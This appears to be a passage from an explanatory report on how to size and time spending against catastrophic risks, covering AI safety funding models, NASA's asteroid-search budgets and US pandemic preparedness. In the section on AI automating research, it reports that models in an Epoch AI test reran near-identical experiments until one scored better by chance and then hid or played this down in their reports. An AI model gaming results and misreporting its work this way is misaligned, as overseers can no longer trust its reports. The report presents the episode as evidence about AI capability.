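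The 3.3 falls to 0.12 with the lowest figure for every input and rises to 153 with the highest. Changing only the expected total work, from 10 to the lowest estimate of 1.4, reduces the 3.3 to 0.46 and reverses the result.

The probabilities have also changed since 2015. In October 2022, the community forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly human ability across most tasks) by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. On those figures, arrival by 2035 was about as likely as arrival in the following 50 years. With a probability ratio of 1 and the other inputs unchanged, the two results become 15 and 3, and both favour preparing for early arrival. The other inputs have surely changed too, but the main reason for focusing on the distant future had been that AI would probably arrive late.

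### How fast should a fund spend?

A foundation has to turn these considerations into a yearly budget. Cook and Corlouer (2022) calculated one in *The optimal timing of spending on AI safety work*, a study for a research group, the Center on Long-Term Risk. They imagined a single funder holding all the money set aside for AI risk by donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with donations and careers. Each year the funder spends some of the money on safety research and some on gaining influence over AI developers, and invests the rest.

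A stripped-down version leaves out influence and has three equations. *M* is the money, *r* its rate of growth, *x* the yearly spending, *R* the stock of research, and *p*(*t*) the probability that AGI arrives at time *t*:

d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *x*

d*R*/d*t* = *x*^η

*U* = ∫ *p*(*t*) · 1/(1 + e^(−*l*(*R* − *R*₀))) d*t*

The money grows with interest and shrinks with spending. Spending adds to research, with diminishing returns because η is less than 1. Cook and Corlouer set η at 0.3, so doubling the year's spending makes research advance only 1.23 times as fast. The last equation gives the overall chance of success, which depends on how much research exists when AGI arrives. The constants *l* and *R*₀ describe how hard the problem is. The funder looks for the spending schedule that maximizes *U*.

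Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were actually spending 3% or less. The 35% rate was for a hard problem with an even chance of AGI by 2030. For a problem of medium difficulty with an even chance of AGI by 2040, the best schedule averaged about 12% a year up to 2030 and raised the chance of success by about 15%, in relative terms, compared with spending a steady 4%. For a hard problem with AGI expected around 2050, the improvement was under 2%, so the timing of the spending hardly mattered.

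These percentages are shares of an existing fund, so they don't show how large the fund should be. They also depend on about 40 inputs estimated by Cook, who reported spending at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". The calculation assumed that the fund was growing by 20% a year. It also relied on an estimate that the movement had $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt the next month. In a follow-up that November, Cook and Corlouer used ranges instead of single guesses and allowed for the fund losing value. The best constant spending rate was then only 4% to 6% a year, still above what they thought funders were spending.

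The shape of the success curve matters as much as any input. Cook and Corlouer used an S-shaped curve, in which a little research barely improves the odds of success, a moderate amount improves them quickly, and further research adds little. A funder with a tenth of the money should therefore save until it can afford enough research to reach the steep part. If returns are logarithmic, the first dollars do the most good, so a small fund would have less reason to wait. Nobody has good evidence on which curve describes AI safety.

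Cook and Corlouer thought the biggest weakness of their analysis was how it treated research by people outside the movement. If outsiders will do most of the research, the fund's schedule makes little difference.

### What a patient funder gains

Several researchers cited by Cook and Corlouer, including Hoeijmakers, Dickens and Trammell, have studied the case for investing now to give more later. Suppose a foundation has $10 million for the problem in the first table, nobody else is working on it, and money earns 5% a year after inflation. Spending everything now gives a 17% chance of success. After 20 years the fund would be worth $26.5 million, enough for a 24% chance, but the savings would be useless if the danger had already arrived. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance of the danger arriving within those 20 years is below about 30%.

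Better knowledge strengthens the case for waiting much more than interest does. If researchers in 20 years could get ten times as much from each dollar, in line with Ord's guess, the same fund would have a 40% chance of success. Waiting would then be better unless the danger had more than a 59% chance of arriving first. Cheap AI labour might multiply the value of each dollar by ten again, which would raise the chance of success to 57% and that threshold to 71%.

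A tenfold gain from knowledge is plausible. Cook and Corlouer guessed that if AGI does not arrive until 2050, only 1% to 30% of research on 2022 language models would still be useful. Their calculation used a decay rate near the optimistic end of that range.

The foundation can also spend some of its money now and save the rest. In the case with interest alone and a 30% chance of early arrival, spending everything now and saving everything both give about a 17% chance of success. Spending half now and half in 20 years gives about 18%, because the first few million dollars account for so much of the benefit in either case. The gain is small, but splitting the money also protects the foundation if its estimate of the date is badly wrong.

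### Leaving the work to AI

By late 2026, cheap AI labour had become a practical reason to wait. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

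Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into categories. Claude then investigated how people carried them out, and a separate Claude model graded how automated they were, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic's models were therefore grading their own contribution. The rise since February is still hard to dismiss, and other evidence supports it. In an internal Anthropic test of choosing the next step at difficult points in research, Claude's score against human researchers rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

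The research group Epoch AI set a harder test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The group gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, 3,000 hours of computing each on specialised chips to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Two newer models that already knew about the human method also failed to match it.

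Both models in the original test reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their reports hid or played this down. Someone had to check everything they submitted. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two more cases, in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the results.

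Anthropic's figure and Epoch's result are compatible, because a model can lead a quarter of a company's research tasks when people choose the questions and review the answers, yet still fail to find a new method by itself. Epoch tested only one human method, and AI is improving fast enough that the result may not hold for long. For now, a funder has better reason to postpone routine engineering than to postpone the search for new ideas.

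Another drawback of waiting for AI labour is that it also speeds up the arrival of the danger. After examining Anthropic for 11 weeks, the independent evaluator METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Safety research gets only a small share of this new labour. In a sample week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's research computing went to safety, as did 12% of the computing for research that AI carried out. Anthropic called these figures conservative because, when work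 helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work.

A funder who waits for AI to become good enough may also have very little time left to use it. Cook and Corlouer guessed that doubling research spending during a final warning period of about six months, when everyone knows that AGI is close, would speed up research by only 3 or 4%, compared with 23% in normal times. Only a few people inside the leading company would have the access and skills to do useful work. Money saved for that period would be worth much more if the field had already trained people who could direct AI researchers and catch their mistakes.

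## How did the United States decide what to spend on finding asteroids?

NASA and its advisers have estimated the cost of finding dangerous asteroids several times since 1992. Comparing these estimates with what the government spent shows how much influence they have had.

### Six telescopes for $50 million

In the early 1990s a few small teams were discovering several new Earth-crossing asteroids a month. At that rate, a nearly complete survey of even the largest ones would have taken more than a century. Congress asked for a faster plan. NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*, which Morrison wrote up in 1992 after a workshop, proposed a network of six telescopes with 2.5-metre mirrors.

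The plan concentrated on objects more than 1 kilometre across, because an asteroid 1 to 2 kilometres wide is about the smallest that could raise enough dust to cool the whole planet. The network would find over 90% of the threatening ones within 20 years. Building it would cost about $50 million and running it about $10 million a year, and other countries might pay half. The workshop expected plenty of warning, since an asteroid on a collision course usually makes hundreds of fairly close passes first.

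NASA began a regular search in 1998 but never built the network. It spent $3 million to $5 million a year on the search for about the next 12 years. That was close to the American half of the network's projected running costs, but it left nothing for new telescopes.

The search went well anyway, partly because of military technology. The LINEAR system used a 1-metre telescope from a Defense Department satellite-tracking programme that could point and read out images quickly. According to *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization* (Stokes, Barbee and colleagues, 2017), LINEAR discovered more near-Earth objects than any other system in every year from 1997 to 2004, and eventually more than a third of all those at least 1 kilometre across. Five surveys, all based in the United States, made about 85% of the discoveries between 2003 and 2014.

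### How NASA priced the remaining danger

In 2002 NASA asked a team of astronomers and defence specialists whether it should also search for smaller objects. NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) gives their answer, an unusually complete calculation of expected loss.

The team began by counting asteroids. Telescopes miss many of them, so the team corrected the counts for what each survey was likely to overlook and fitted a curve to the result. About a fifth of near-Earth asteroids have orbits that come within 7.5 million kilometres of the Earth's. For these potentially hazardous objects, the number wider than *D* kilometres is roughly:

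*N*(>*D*) = 198 × *D*^(−2.354)

This gives about 200 hazardous objects over 1 kilometre and 20,000 over 140 metres. Halving the diameter makes them about five times as common.

The next step was to estimate the impact rate. Each hazardous object has about a 1 in 120 million chance of hitting the Earth in a given year. There were about 25,000 objects roughly 100 metres wide, so one should hit about every 4,800 years.

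The team then estimated that an object of that size would destroy everything within about 30 kilometres. That area would contain 34,000 people if people were spread evenly over the globe. With a 1 in 4,800 chance of such an impact each year, that works out to about 7 deaths a year. About three-quarters of impacts would kill nobody, because they would happen over oceans or empty land, and a few would kill far more than the average. For objects of all sizes, the team estimated 61 deaths a year from impacts on land, or 51 after excluding the objects that existing surveys would have found by 2008.

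For impacts at sea, the team counted everyone living where a tsunami would reach. That came to 156 people a year, again leaving out objects already found. Most would have time to get away, and the team thought perhaps a tenth would die, so it treated these "casualties" as a stand-in for property damage.

The largest impacts were the hardest to assess, because nobody has seen one. The team assumed that an object about 1.6 kilometres wide would kill 10% of humanity, rising with size to 90% for an object 10 kilometres wide. This gave an estimated average of about 1,000 deaths a year before any searching, and 88 a year from the large objects still undiscovered in 2008.

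The remaining risk was about 300 casualties a year, with a range of 81 to 1,105. The team valued each life at $1.6 million, a world average it derived by adjusting an American figure of about $7 million for income, and added $98,000 per person for economic losses. At those values, the remaining risk amounted to losses of about $500 million a year.

### The cost per casualty

The team recommended finding 90% of hazardous objects over 140 metres, which would reduce the 300 casualties a year to fewer than 30. It identified several systems that could do this within 7 to 20 years, for $236 million to $397 million.

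The cost of preventing each casualty depends on how long people use the catalogue. Once complete, it would prevent about 270 casualties a year. Over 20 years of use, the cost would be $44,000 to $74,000 per casualty prevented, and over a century it would be about $9,000 to $15,000.

Those prices understate the cost per death prevented if some casualties survive. If only a tenth of the tsunami casualties died, the catalogue would prevent about 140 deaths a year rather than 270, and the 20-year cost would rise to between $85,000 and $143,000 per death prevented.

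Finding an asteroid also doesn't deflect it. The team assumed that people would have years or decades to push a threatening object off course, although in 2003 nobody had tried. If deflection worked only half the time, the cost per death would double again, to at most about $290,000, which is still far below $1.6 million.

The price of a deflection mission makes less difference, because one would rarely be needed. At the team's estimated impact rates, an object over 140 metres hits the Earth about once in 6,000 years, or about a 1.7% chance per century. Even a $3 billion mission would therefore add only about $50 million to the expected cost over a century.

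These estimates suggest that the search is good value for money, but they don't show how much to spend on it. The team compared 28 designs and reported the return on each, so readers can see what spending more would achieve.

| Design | Cost, including ten years of operation | Estimated benefit over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Keep LINEAR running | $12.5 million | $11 billion |
| New 1-metre telescope in Hawaii | $32 million | $33 billion |
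| 2-metre space telescope in low Earth orbit | $269 million | $45 billion |
| 2-metre space telescope in an orbit like that of Venus | $374 million | $47 billion |

The small Hawaiian telescope returns about $1,000 for every dollar. The most expensive design in the table would cost another $342 million and add about $14 billion in benefits, or about $40 for each extra dollar. That is still an excellent return if the estimates are anywhere near right. The Hawaiian telescope would find many of the large asteroids that account for much of the danger, but it could not reach the 140-metre goal within 20 years.

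### The tsunami risk almost disappears

In 2017 Stokes and colleagues, a new team that included several members of the old one, repeated the exercise with better models. They put the remaining risk at about 180 casualties a year as of 2023. Although the total had not changed dramatically since 2003, the causes of the risk had changed.

| Cause | 2003 study: all objects | 2003 study: still undiscovered in 2008 | 2017 study: all objects | 2017 study: still undiscovered in 2023 |
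|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blast and heat on land | 61 | 51 | 47 | about 9 |
| Tsunamis | 182 | 156 | 3 | about 2 |
| Global climate effects | 1,011 | 88 | 2,435 | about 170 |
| Total casualties a year | about 1,250 | about 300 | about 2,500 | about 180 |

Tsunamis had made up more than half of the remaining risk in 2003. The new models showed that smaller asteroids mostly explode in the air and that such explosions rarely raise dangerous waves. The 2017 figures are also for expected casualties, whereas the 2003 figures included everyone in the flooded area.

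The estimate for global effects went up. The 2003 team had assumed a typical speed and density, and its central estimate was that only asteroids wider than about 1.4 kilometres could harm the whole world. The 2017 team allowed for unusually fast or dense asteroids and found that about half of those 1 kilometre wide could do so. But it reused the 2003 study's figure for the share of humanity that would die, so the largest number in both studies rests on the same untested assumption.

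These changes weakened the original reason for the 140-metre goal. In 2003 the team chose it to deal with land impacts and tsunamis, which accounted for about 200 of the 300 remaining casualties. By 2017 those two hazards accounted for only about 10 of the 180. The goal still made sense to the new team, mainly because a telescope that can find 140-metre objects will also find the larger ones that earlier surveys missed.

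The search had become more expensive too. The 2017 team expected it to cost $750 million to $2 billion and to reduce the remaining risk to below 80 casualties a year. That is $375,000 to $1 million per casualty avoided over 20 years, more than eight times the 2003 figure. The team valued the whole remaining risk at $757 million a year. If that value falls in proportion to casualties, the finished catalogue would save about $420 million a year and repay its cost within about two to five years.

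### A law with no money

In 2005 Congress acted on the 2003 study by setting NASA the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, but it provided no money for the work. Over the next five years, NASA's search received less than $4 million a year, according to *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019). That was about 0.02% of the agency's spending, and less than it spent on travel for headquarters staff. Even the cheapest system that the 2003 team thought could reach the goal would have cost about $12 million a year, spread over two decades.

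In 2010, the National Research Council committee responded to this gap by declining to define an "optimal" budget and instead estimating what NASA could do with three different ones. It estimated that NASA would never reach the 2005 goal on $10 million a year. With $50 million a year, NASA could probably reach the goal by 2030 using a telescope on the ground, though it would need the full amount for about four years. With $250 million a year for somewhat less than a decade, it could also search from space and test a way to deflect an asteroid.

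The committee commissioned independent cost estimates but decided not to rely on them because most of the technology was too immature. Officials could see what each budget would buy, but the committee did not calculate the benefit of each one, so officials had to decide for themselves whether the results were worth the cost.

### Why the money finally came

NASA's spending on asteroids rose from $3.7 million in 2009 to about $150 million in 2019. The case for searching had hardly changed, so Dreier, chief of space policy at the Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration, looked for political explanations.

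The first big increase came in the budget request for 2011, which raised funding for the search from under $4 million to about $20 million. The Obama administration had just cancelled a programme to return astronauts to the Moon and was considering sending them to an asteroid instead. NASA said in the request that the search would find asteroids that "may be destinations and resources" for exploration. It also cited the 2010 committee's report, so the interest in exploration and the report probably both contributed to the increase.

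NASA asked to double the budget again, to $40 million, for 2014. The request again explicitly tied the increase to a planned mission. This time NASA wanted to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit, and it first had to find a suitable one. The White House had already settled the figure when an asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013, injuring more than a thousand people.

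The last jump in funding paid for DART, the spacecraft that later hit Dimorphos. Congress began funding it in 2017, two years before NASA formally proposed the mission. Dreier thinks Congress probably did so because the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which would manage DART, had no other planetary missions coming up.

The evidence for the astronaut explanation is stronger than the evidence for the Maryland one, because NASA gave the first reason in its budget documents, while the second is inferred from timing. Neither shows that the danger didn't matter. DART was a useful test and cost far less than the committee's largest programme. In 2019, DART was expected to cost about $314 million over eight years.

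| Year of estimate | What the advisers costed | What NASA spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, perhaps half from abroad | $3–5 million a year from 1998 |
| 2003 | $236–397 million over 7–20 years | Less than $4 million a year until 2009 |
| 2010 | $10 million, $50 million or $250 million a year | $5.8 million in 2010, $20.4 million in 2012, $50 million in 2016 |
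| 2017 | $750 million–2 billion over 9–25 years | $76 million in 2018 and $157 million in 2019, more than half of it for DART |

In every period before 2016, NASA spent less than its advisers thought necessary to meet the goal at the time. Funding came when the search also served something that NASA or Congress already wanted, though governments may also neglect prevention for more general reasons.

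### The search in late 2026

NASA missed the 2020 deadline by a wide margin. It had found about 45% of the objects over 140 metres by April 2025, up from 24% in 2014, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The auditors reported that only one full-time civil servant oversaw the planetary defence office, with help from one contractor. They also cited a Pew survey in which six in ten Americans called watching for dangerous asteroids a top priority for NASA.

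NASA's main hope of reaching the goal is NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat, including those that reflect little sunlight. It can also look closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground can. It is designed to find two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids over 140 metres within five years, and NASA expects it to reach 90% in 10 to 12 years.

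The NEO Surveyor space telescope entered NASA's competitions for planetary science missions several times and never won, because its main purpose was protection rather than science. The asteroid search had trouble getting money for the same reason. The project moved ahead only after NASA gave planetary defence its own budget. A shortage of funds then delayed the launch from 2026 to no later than June 2028 and raised the expected cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. The $600 million increase is larger than the total cost of any system in the 2003 study, though those systems used simpler telescopes and were priced two decades earlier.

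If NEO Surveyor launches in 2028 and performs as planned, NASA will reach the goal it was due to meet by 2020 in about 2038 to 2040. NASA's *NEO Surveyor's Sunshade Gets Inspected* (2026) shows the spacecraft's sunshade being inspected in a clean room at BAE Systems in October 2026.

The delay has not led to a disaster, but one was always unlikely. At the impact rates the 2003 team estimated, the chance of an object over 140 metres hitting the Earth in any 20-year period is about 1 in 300.

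Asteroid 2024 YR4, which briefly had a 3.1% chance of hitting the Earth, was about 60 metres across, too small to count towards the 140-metre goal. But it tested NASA's ability to track a threat and warn the public. When auditors reviewed NASA's work in 2014, the agency had no official procedure for announcing a possible impact. By January 2025 it had one, along with the telescopes and orbit specialists to follow the object until the danger disappeared. Larger budgets over the preceding decade paid for that capacity.

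NASA's future budgets are uncertain. For fiscal year 2027, the Trump administration requested $18.8 billion for the agency, down from $24.4 billion the year before, including $3.9 billion for science. A Senate subcommittee proposed $24.9 billion, with $7.43 billion for science (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*), and the House committee proposed $24.4 billion, with $6 billion for science. Planetary defence has its own budget line within planetary science, so a cut as large as the administration requested would put pressure on its funding. The administration's 2026 request had already proposed cancelling a mission to Apophis, an asteroid about 1,100 feet wide that will pass within 20,000 miles of the Earth in April 2029.

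Other countries have contributed more to studying asteroids than to finding them. Europe built Hera, the probe now examining the damage DART did. Japan supplied Hera's thermal camera and has also brought back samples from two near-Earth asteroids, Itokawa and Ryugu. Anyone planning a deflection needs to know what asteroids are made of, because a loose pile of rubble may respond to a collision differently from solid rock.

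### What the early millions bought

The early surveys found most of the largest near-Earth asteroids, and none of them is on course to hit the Earth in the near future. The 2003 team projected that this would remove about three-quarters of the total risk by 2008. NASA had spent roughly $45 million on the search by then.

The benefit is even larger under the 2017 estimates, in which asteroids between 1 and 2 kilometres wide account for about 70% of the total risk. These are much easier to find than smaller ones, so the Spaceguard workshop was right to start with objects over 1 kilometre. Dividing each programme's price by the casualties it would prevent gives a rough comparison of their costs.

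| Programme | Cost | Casualties prevented a year | Cost per casualty over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys from 1998 to 2019, on the 2017 risk estimates | about $360 million | about 2,300 | about $8,000 |
| The 2003 proposal, on the 2003 risk estimates | $236–397 million | about 270 | $44,000–74,000 |
| The 2017 proposal, on the 2017 risk estimates | $750 million–2 billion | about 100 | $375,000–1 million |

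The figures are not adjusted for inflation, and the first row excludes spending after 2019 and by other countries. But the gap between the first and last rows is so large that even considerable errors would not eliminate it. The early surveys achieved roughly 50 to 125 times as much per dollar as the next system would. Diminishing returns would produce this pattern, although the early surveys also benefited from a telescope system that the military had already developed.

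Before the surveys, a government had to treat a global catastrophe from an asteroid as a small but real possibility in any year. Afterwards, it could rule out most of the asteroids capable of causing one. The surveys didn't prevent any impacts, because the asteroids they found were going to miss the Earth anyway. The 2003 team wrote of "eliminating" risk, while the 2017 team more often wrote of "characterizing" it, which is more accurate.

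As with any study of an unlikely danger, most of the search's value lay in the chance of finding a threat. If it had found an asteroid on course to hit Earth, engineers could have had decades to develop a way to deflect it. Finding none was also useful, because it gave governments a sound reason not to build an expensive permanent defence against large asteroids.

Findings from asteroid surveys also stay useful longer than findings about most other dangers. Because orbits are predictable, a discovery made in 1999 is still useful today and costs little to keep up to date. Influenza viruses, by contrast, change from year to year, so researchers have to keep monitoring them.

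## How did governments size pandemic preparation before a pandemic came?

Astronomers can usually find out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth by watching it longer. Waiting for evidence is riskier with a new influenza virus, because by the time it is clearly spreading, it may be too late to make and distribute a vaccine. A government therefore has to set a budget while the danger is still mostly a guess. The United States did so in 1976 and 2005.

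### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

In January 1976 influenza spread through Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. One recruit refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Laboratory tests showed that he and three others had a swine flu virus related to the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic. *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg's inquiry for the next health secretary, describes what officials knew by March. The camp had 13 confirmed cases and perhaps 500 infections, and there was no sign of the virus spreading between people anywhere else in the world. But hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it, and specialists believed that a change this large in a flu virus normally led to a pandemic.

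Expert advisers met on 10 March at the Center for Disease Control (CDC). Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they never stated or debated these figures. The CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memo that called a pandemic a "strong possibility" and proposed vaccinating 213 million people in three months for $134 million. When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked an official for the probability, the official answered "Unknown". Mathews took this to mean more than zero and thought that was enough to justify acting. The same day, five days after the advisers met, Mathews told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans, although most of the advisers had thought a pandemic unlikely.

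Whether the vaccination program was worth funding depended on the odds of an epidemic. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976), published on 30 September, the day before vaccinations began, estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody did anything to prevent it. If half the population had taken the vaccine and it had protected 80% of them, it would have prevented $2.4 billion of that loss. On this rough calculation, the $135 million that Congress voted would have been worth spending if the chance of an epidemic was above about 5.6%, which is well inside the advisers' range.

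Valuing deaths as officials do today would lower that threshold. *The Swine Flu Program* (Staats, 1977), a review by Congress's auditors, reports that the 1968 pandemic killed about 27,500 Americans. At $10 million per death, a repeat would cost $275 billion, and the same vaccination programme would prevent $110 billion of it. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) puts the programme's direct cost at less than $500 million in mid-2000s dollars. On those figures, the programme would break even at a pandemic probability below 0.5%.

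### Making the vaccine and using it

Neither calculation shows that the government should have started vaccinating people immediately. It could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited for a second outbreak. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make the government switch from vaccinating to stockpiling, but no one at the meeting answered him. The CDC's staff had already rejected stockpiling because the vaccine took two weeks to work and they feared that air passengers would spread the virus faster than clinics could respond.

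In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer had combined the decision to make vaccine with the decision to vaccinate everyone, though the two had different deadlines. Manufacturers needed to know within about two weeks whether to make vaccine, because they grew it in fertilised eggs and would soon slaughter the roosters. The decision to vaccinate everyone could have waited for an agreed trigger, such as another outbreak of a given size. Sceptical state officials said later that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of the virus reappearing.

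That might have been fast enough, since Staats notes that the 1957 and 1968 viruses each took somewhat less than six months to reach all the major regions of the world. Stockpiling would still have been a gamble, because two months is a large part of six. But about $100 million of the estimated $134 million was for the vaccine itself, so a stockpile would have kept most of the protection available. It would also have avoided exposing millions of people to a side effect before anyone knew they needed the vaccine, which makes this a clear case of quasi-option value.

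The programme still started late because manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them against lawsuits, which delayed the first deliveries from July to October. Clinics then vaccinated more than 40 million people in about ten weeks, twice as many as in any earlier flu season, but the pandemic never came.

However, doctors started reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and occasionally death, among people who had been vaccinated. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* covers 532 patients who had recently had the vaccine, and estimates the added risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 extra cases among 40 million people. Sencer and Millar argue that the benefits would have far outweighed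 this risk if the virus had been circulating. They are probably right, but by December there was no sign that the virus was circulating.

The program's burden went beyond the $135 million. Staats, who headed the auditing agency GAO, found that health departments had put off other work, including a city's school immunisation campaign and a county's diabetes screening. The CDC had planned to extend a new measles strategy to four more states but reached only two. According to GAO, people later filed 3,329 injury claims seeking about $3.16 billion.

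Sencer and Millar still defend the decision because they think overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. They ran the programme, and Sencer lost his job when it ended, so they aren't neutral judges. They concede that the decision to start vaccinating based on one outbreak deserves serious debate. Paying for the vaccine was reasonable even if a pandemic was unlikely, so the strongest criticism is about how the government responded to that small probability.

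### The $7.1 billion influenza plan of 2005

The next large request followed the spread of H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed six people in Hong Kong in 1997. Lister (2005) told Congress in *Pandemic Influenza* that by November 2005 the virus had infected more than 120 people and killed more than 60. It was far deadlier per case than the virus at Fort Dix, but most people were catching it from birds. The fear was that it would change into a form that spread easily between people.

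In a letter to Congress, *Requests for FY 2005 Budget Amendments*, President Bush (2005) asked for $7.1 billion to prepare for a pandemic, at least 14 times the cost of the 1976 programme after inflation. About $6.2 billion was for stockpiling vaccines and antiviral drugs and developing faster ways to make vaccine. Another $644 million was for domestic preparations and $251 million for detecting and containing outbreaks. The main goals were to have enough manufacturing capacity to make vaccine for the whole country within six months and enough antivirals for a quarter of the population.

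These goals gave the budget a clearer basis than the 1976 budget had, since people could at least check whether the money would be enough to meet them. But the letter included no probability of a pandemic and no estimate of the losses the plan would prevent, so it didn't show why six months or a quarter of the population was the right target.

Congress provided $3.8 billion in December 2005 and another $2.3 billion in June 2006. CBO, the budget office that advises Congress, found that the first sum mostly went where the administration had asked, with more than requested for state and local planning. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007) lists the money that Congress set aside for pandemic influenza at the Department of Health and Human Services:

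| Fiscal year | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2004 | $50 million |
| 2005 | $182 million |
| 2006 | $5,683 million |
| 2007 | $100 million |

Almost 95% of the four years' funding came in a single year, which suits factories and staff poorly because they need support every year. Congress considered another $625 million in 2007 but did not enact it. The totals are also an imperfect measure of pandemic spending, because the department may have spent other money on the same work and a bigger vaccine industry also helps against seasonal flu.

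The purchases included a year-round supply of eggs, under an early $10 million contract, and another $10 million for sewers so that the country's only factory for injectable flu vaccine could expand. Most of the spending went to preparedness and little to research.

The country used some of its purchases sooner than expected, when a different virus, a new H1N1 influenza, began to spread in 2009. The government sent about 11 million courses of antiviral drugs from its stockpile to the states. Vaccine production was less successful, and most doses arrived after the autumn wave had peaked. The pandemic was much milder than the one officials had planned for, so it did not fully test the plan.

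### From $60 billion a year to $712 billion

In 2016 the Commission on a Global Health Risk Framework for the Future, an international panel organised through the US National Academy of Medicine, estimated the expected loss from pandemics at about $60 billion a year. It asked for $4.5 billion a year of new spending, including about $1 billion for research and development.

The $60 billion estimate left out the value of the lives lost. Fan, Jamison and Summers included it in *The Inclusive Cost of Pandemic Influenza Risk* (2016), an earlier version of their $500 billion estimate, and reached $570 billion for influenza alone. Lost income is about 40% of the cost of a moderately severe pandemic but only 12% of the cost of a severe one.

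In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) covered epidemics of every kind and counted what children lose when schools close.

| Estimate | What it counts | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 commission | Lost income | $60 billion |
| Fan and colleagues, 2016 | Lost income ($80 billion) and deaths ($490 billion) from influenza | $570 billion |
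| Fan and colleagues, 2018 | Lost income and deaths from influenza | about $500 billion |
| Glennerster and colleagues, 2023 | Deaths ($519 billion), lost output ($112 billion) and lost schooling ($81 billion) from all epidemics | $712 billion |

Part of the last increase comes from how the loss was calculated. Glennerster and colleagues assume that losses will grow as people get richer, and they convert the rising losses into a constant annual sum. With their discount rate of 4% and income growth of 1.6%, this multiplies the current loss by 0.04/(0.04 − 0.016), or about 1.67. The expected loss in their starting year is about $427 billion, which is below the 2018 estimate. Their figures imply about 240,000 deaths a year, a third of the number in the earlier work, partly because they base the frequency of epidemics on the past 20 years, which were unusually quiet. But they value each death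 at $1.3 million, compared with about $700,000 implied by the 2016 study's totals.

So the large change came from putting a value on deaths. The later estimates are close to each other, though they are based on quite different assumptions.

### Why the rare pandemics dominate

Large pandemics are too rare for anyone to count how often each size occurs. Glennerster and colleagues follow an earlier study that got round this by splitting the problem in two. Records going back to 1600 show how common severe epidemics are relative to mild ones, and the last 20 years of data show how often epidemics of any size now arrive. Combining the two gives the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than *i* people per 1,000. With the study's numbers filled in, it is roughly:

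P(worse than *i*) = 0.133 × [1 + 125(*i* − 0.001)]^(−0.71)

They estimate that Covid-19 killed 0.32 people per 1,000 a year, and their formula gives about a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic at least that deadly. The yearly chance of one at least ten times as deadly is about 0.19%. Such a pandemic is about a fifth as likely but kills at least ten times as many people, so it adds more to expected deaths. Under this formula, pandemics at least as deadly as Covid-19 account for almost nine-tenths of all expected pandemic deaths.

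The next step is to estimate the losses at each level of severity. Deaths rise in direct proportion to severity. The study's estimate of lost output comes from a line fitted through five epidemics: the 1918 influenza, SARS, Ebola, Zika and Covid-19. It gives a yearly loss of 2.09 × *i*^0.46 per cent of world income, so a pandemic ten times as deadly does about three times as much economic damage. Five cases are very few, and three of them were small outbreaks. The study sets lost schooling at 10/13.8 of lost output, the ratio seen in Covid-19.

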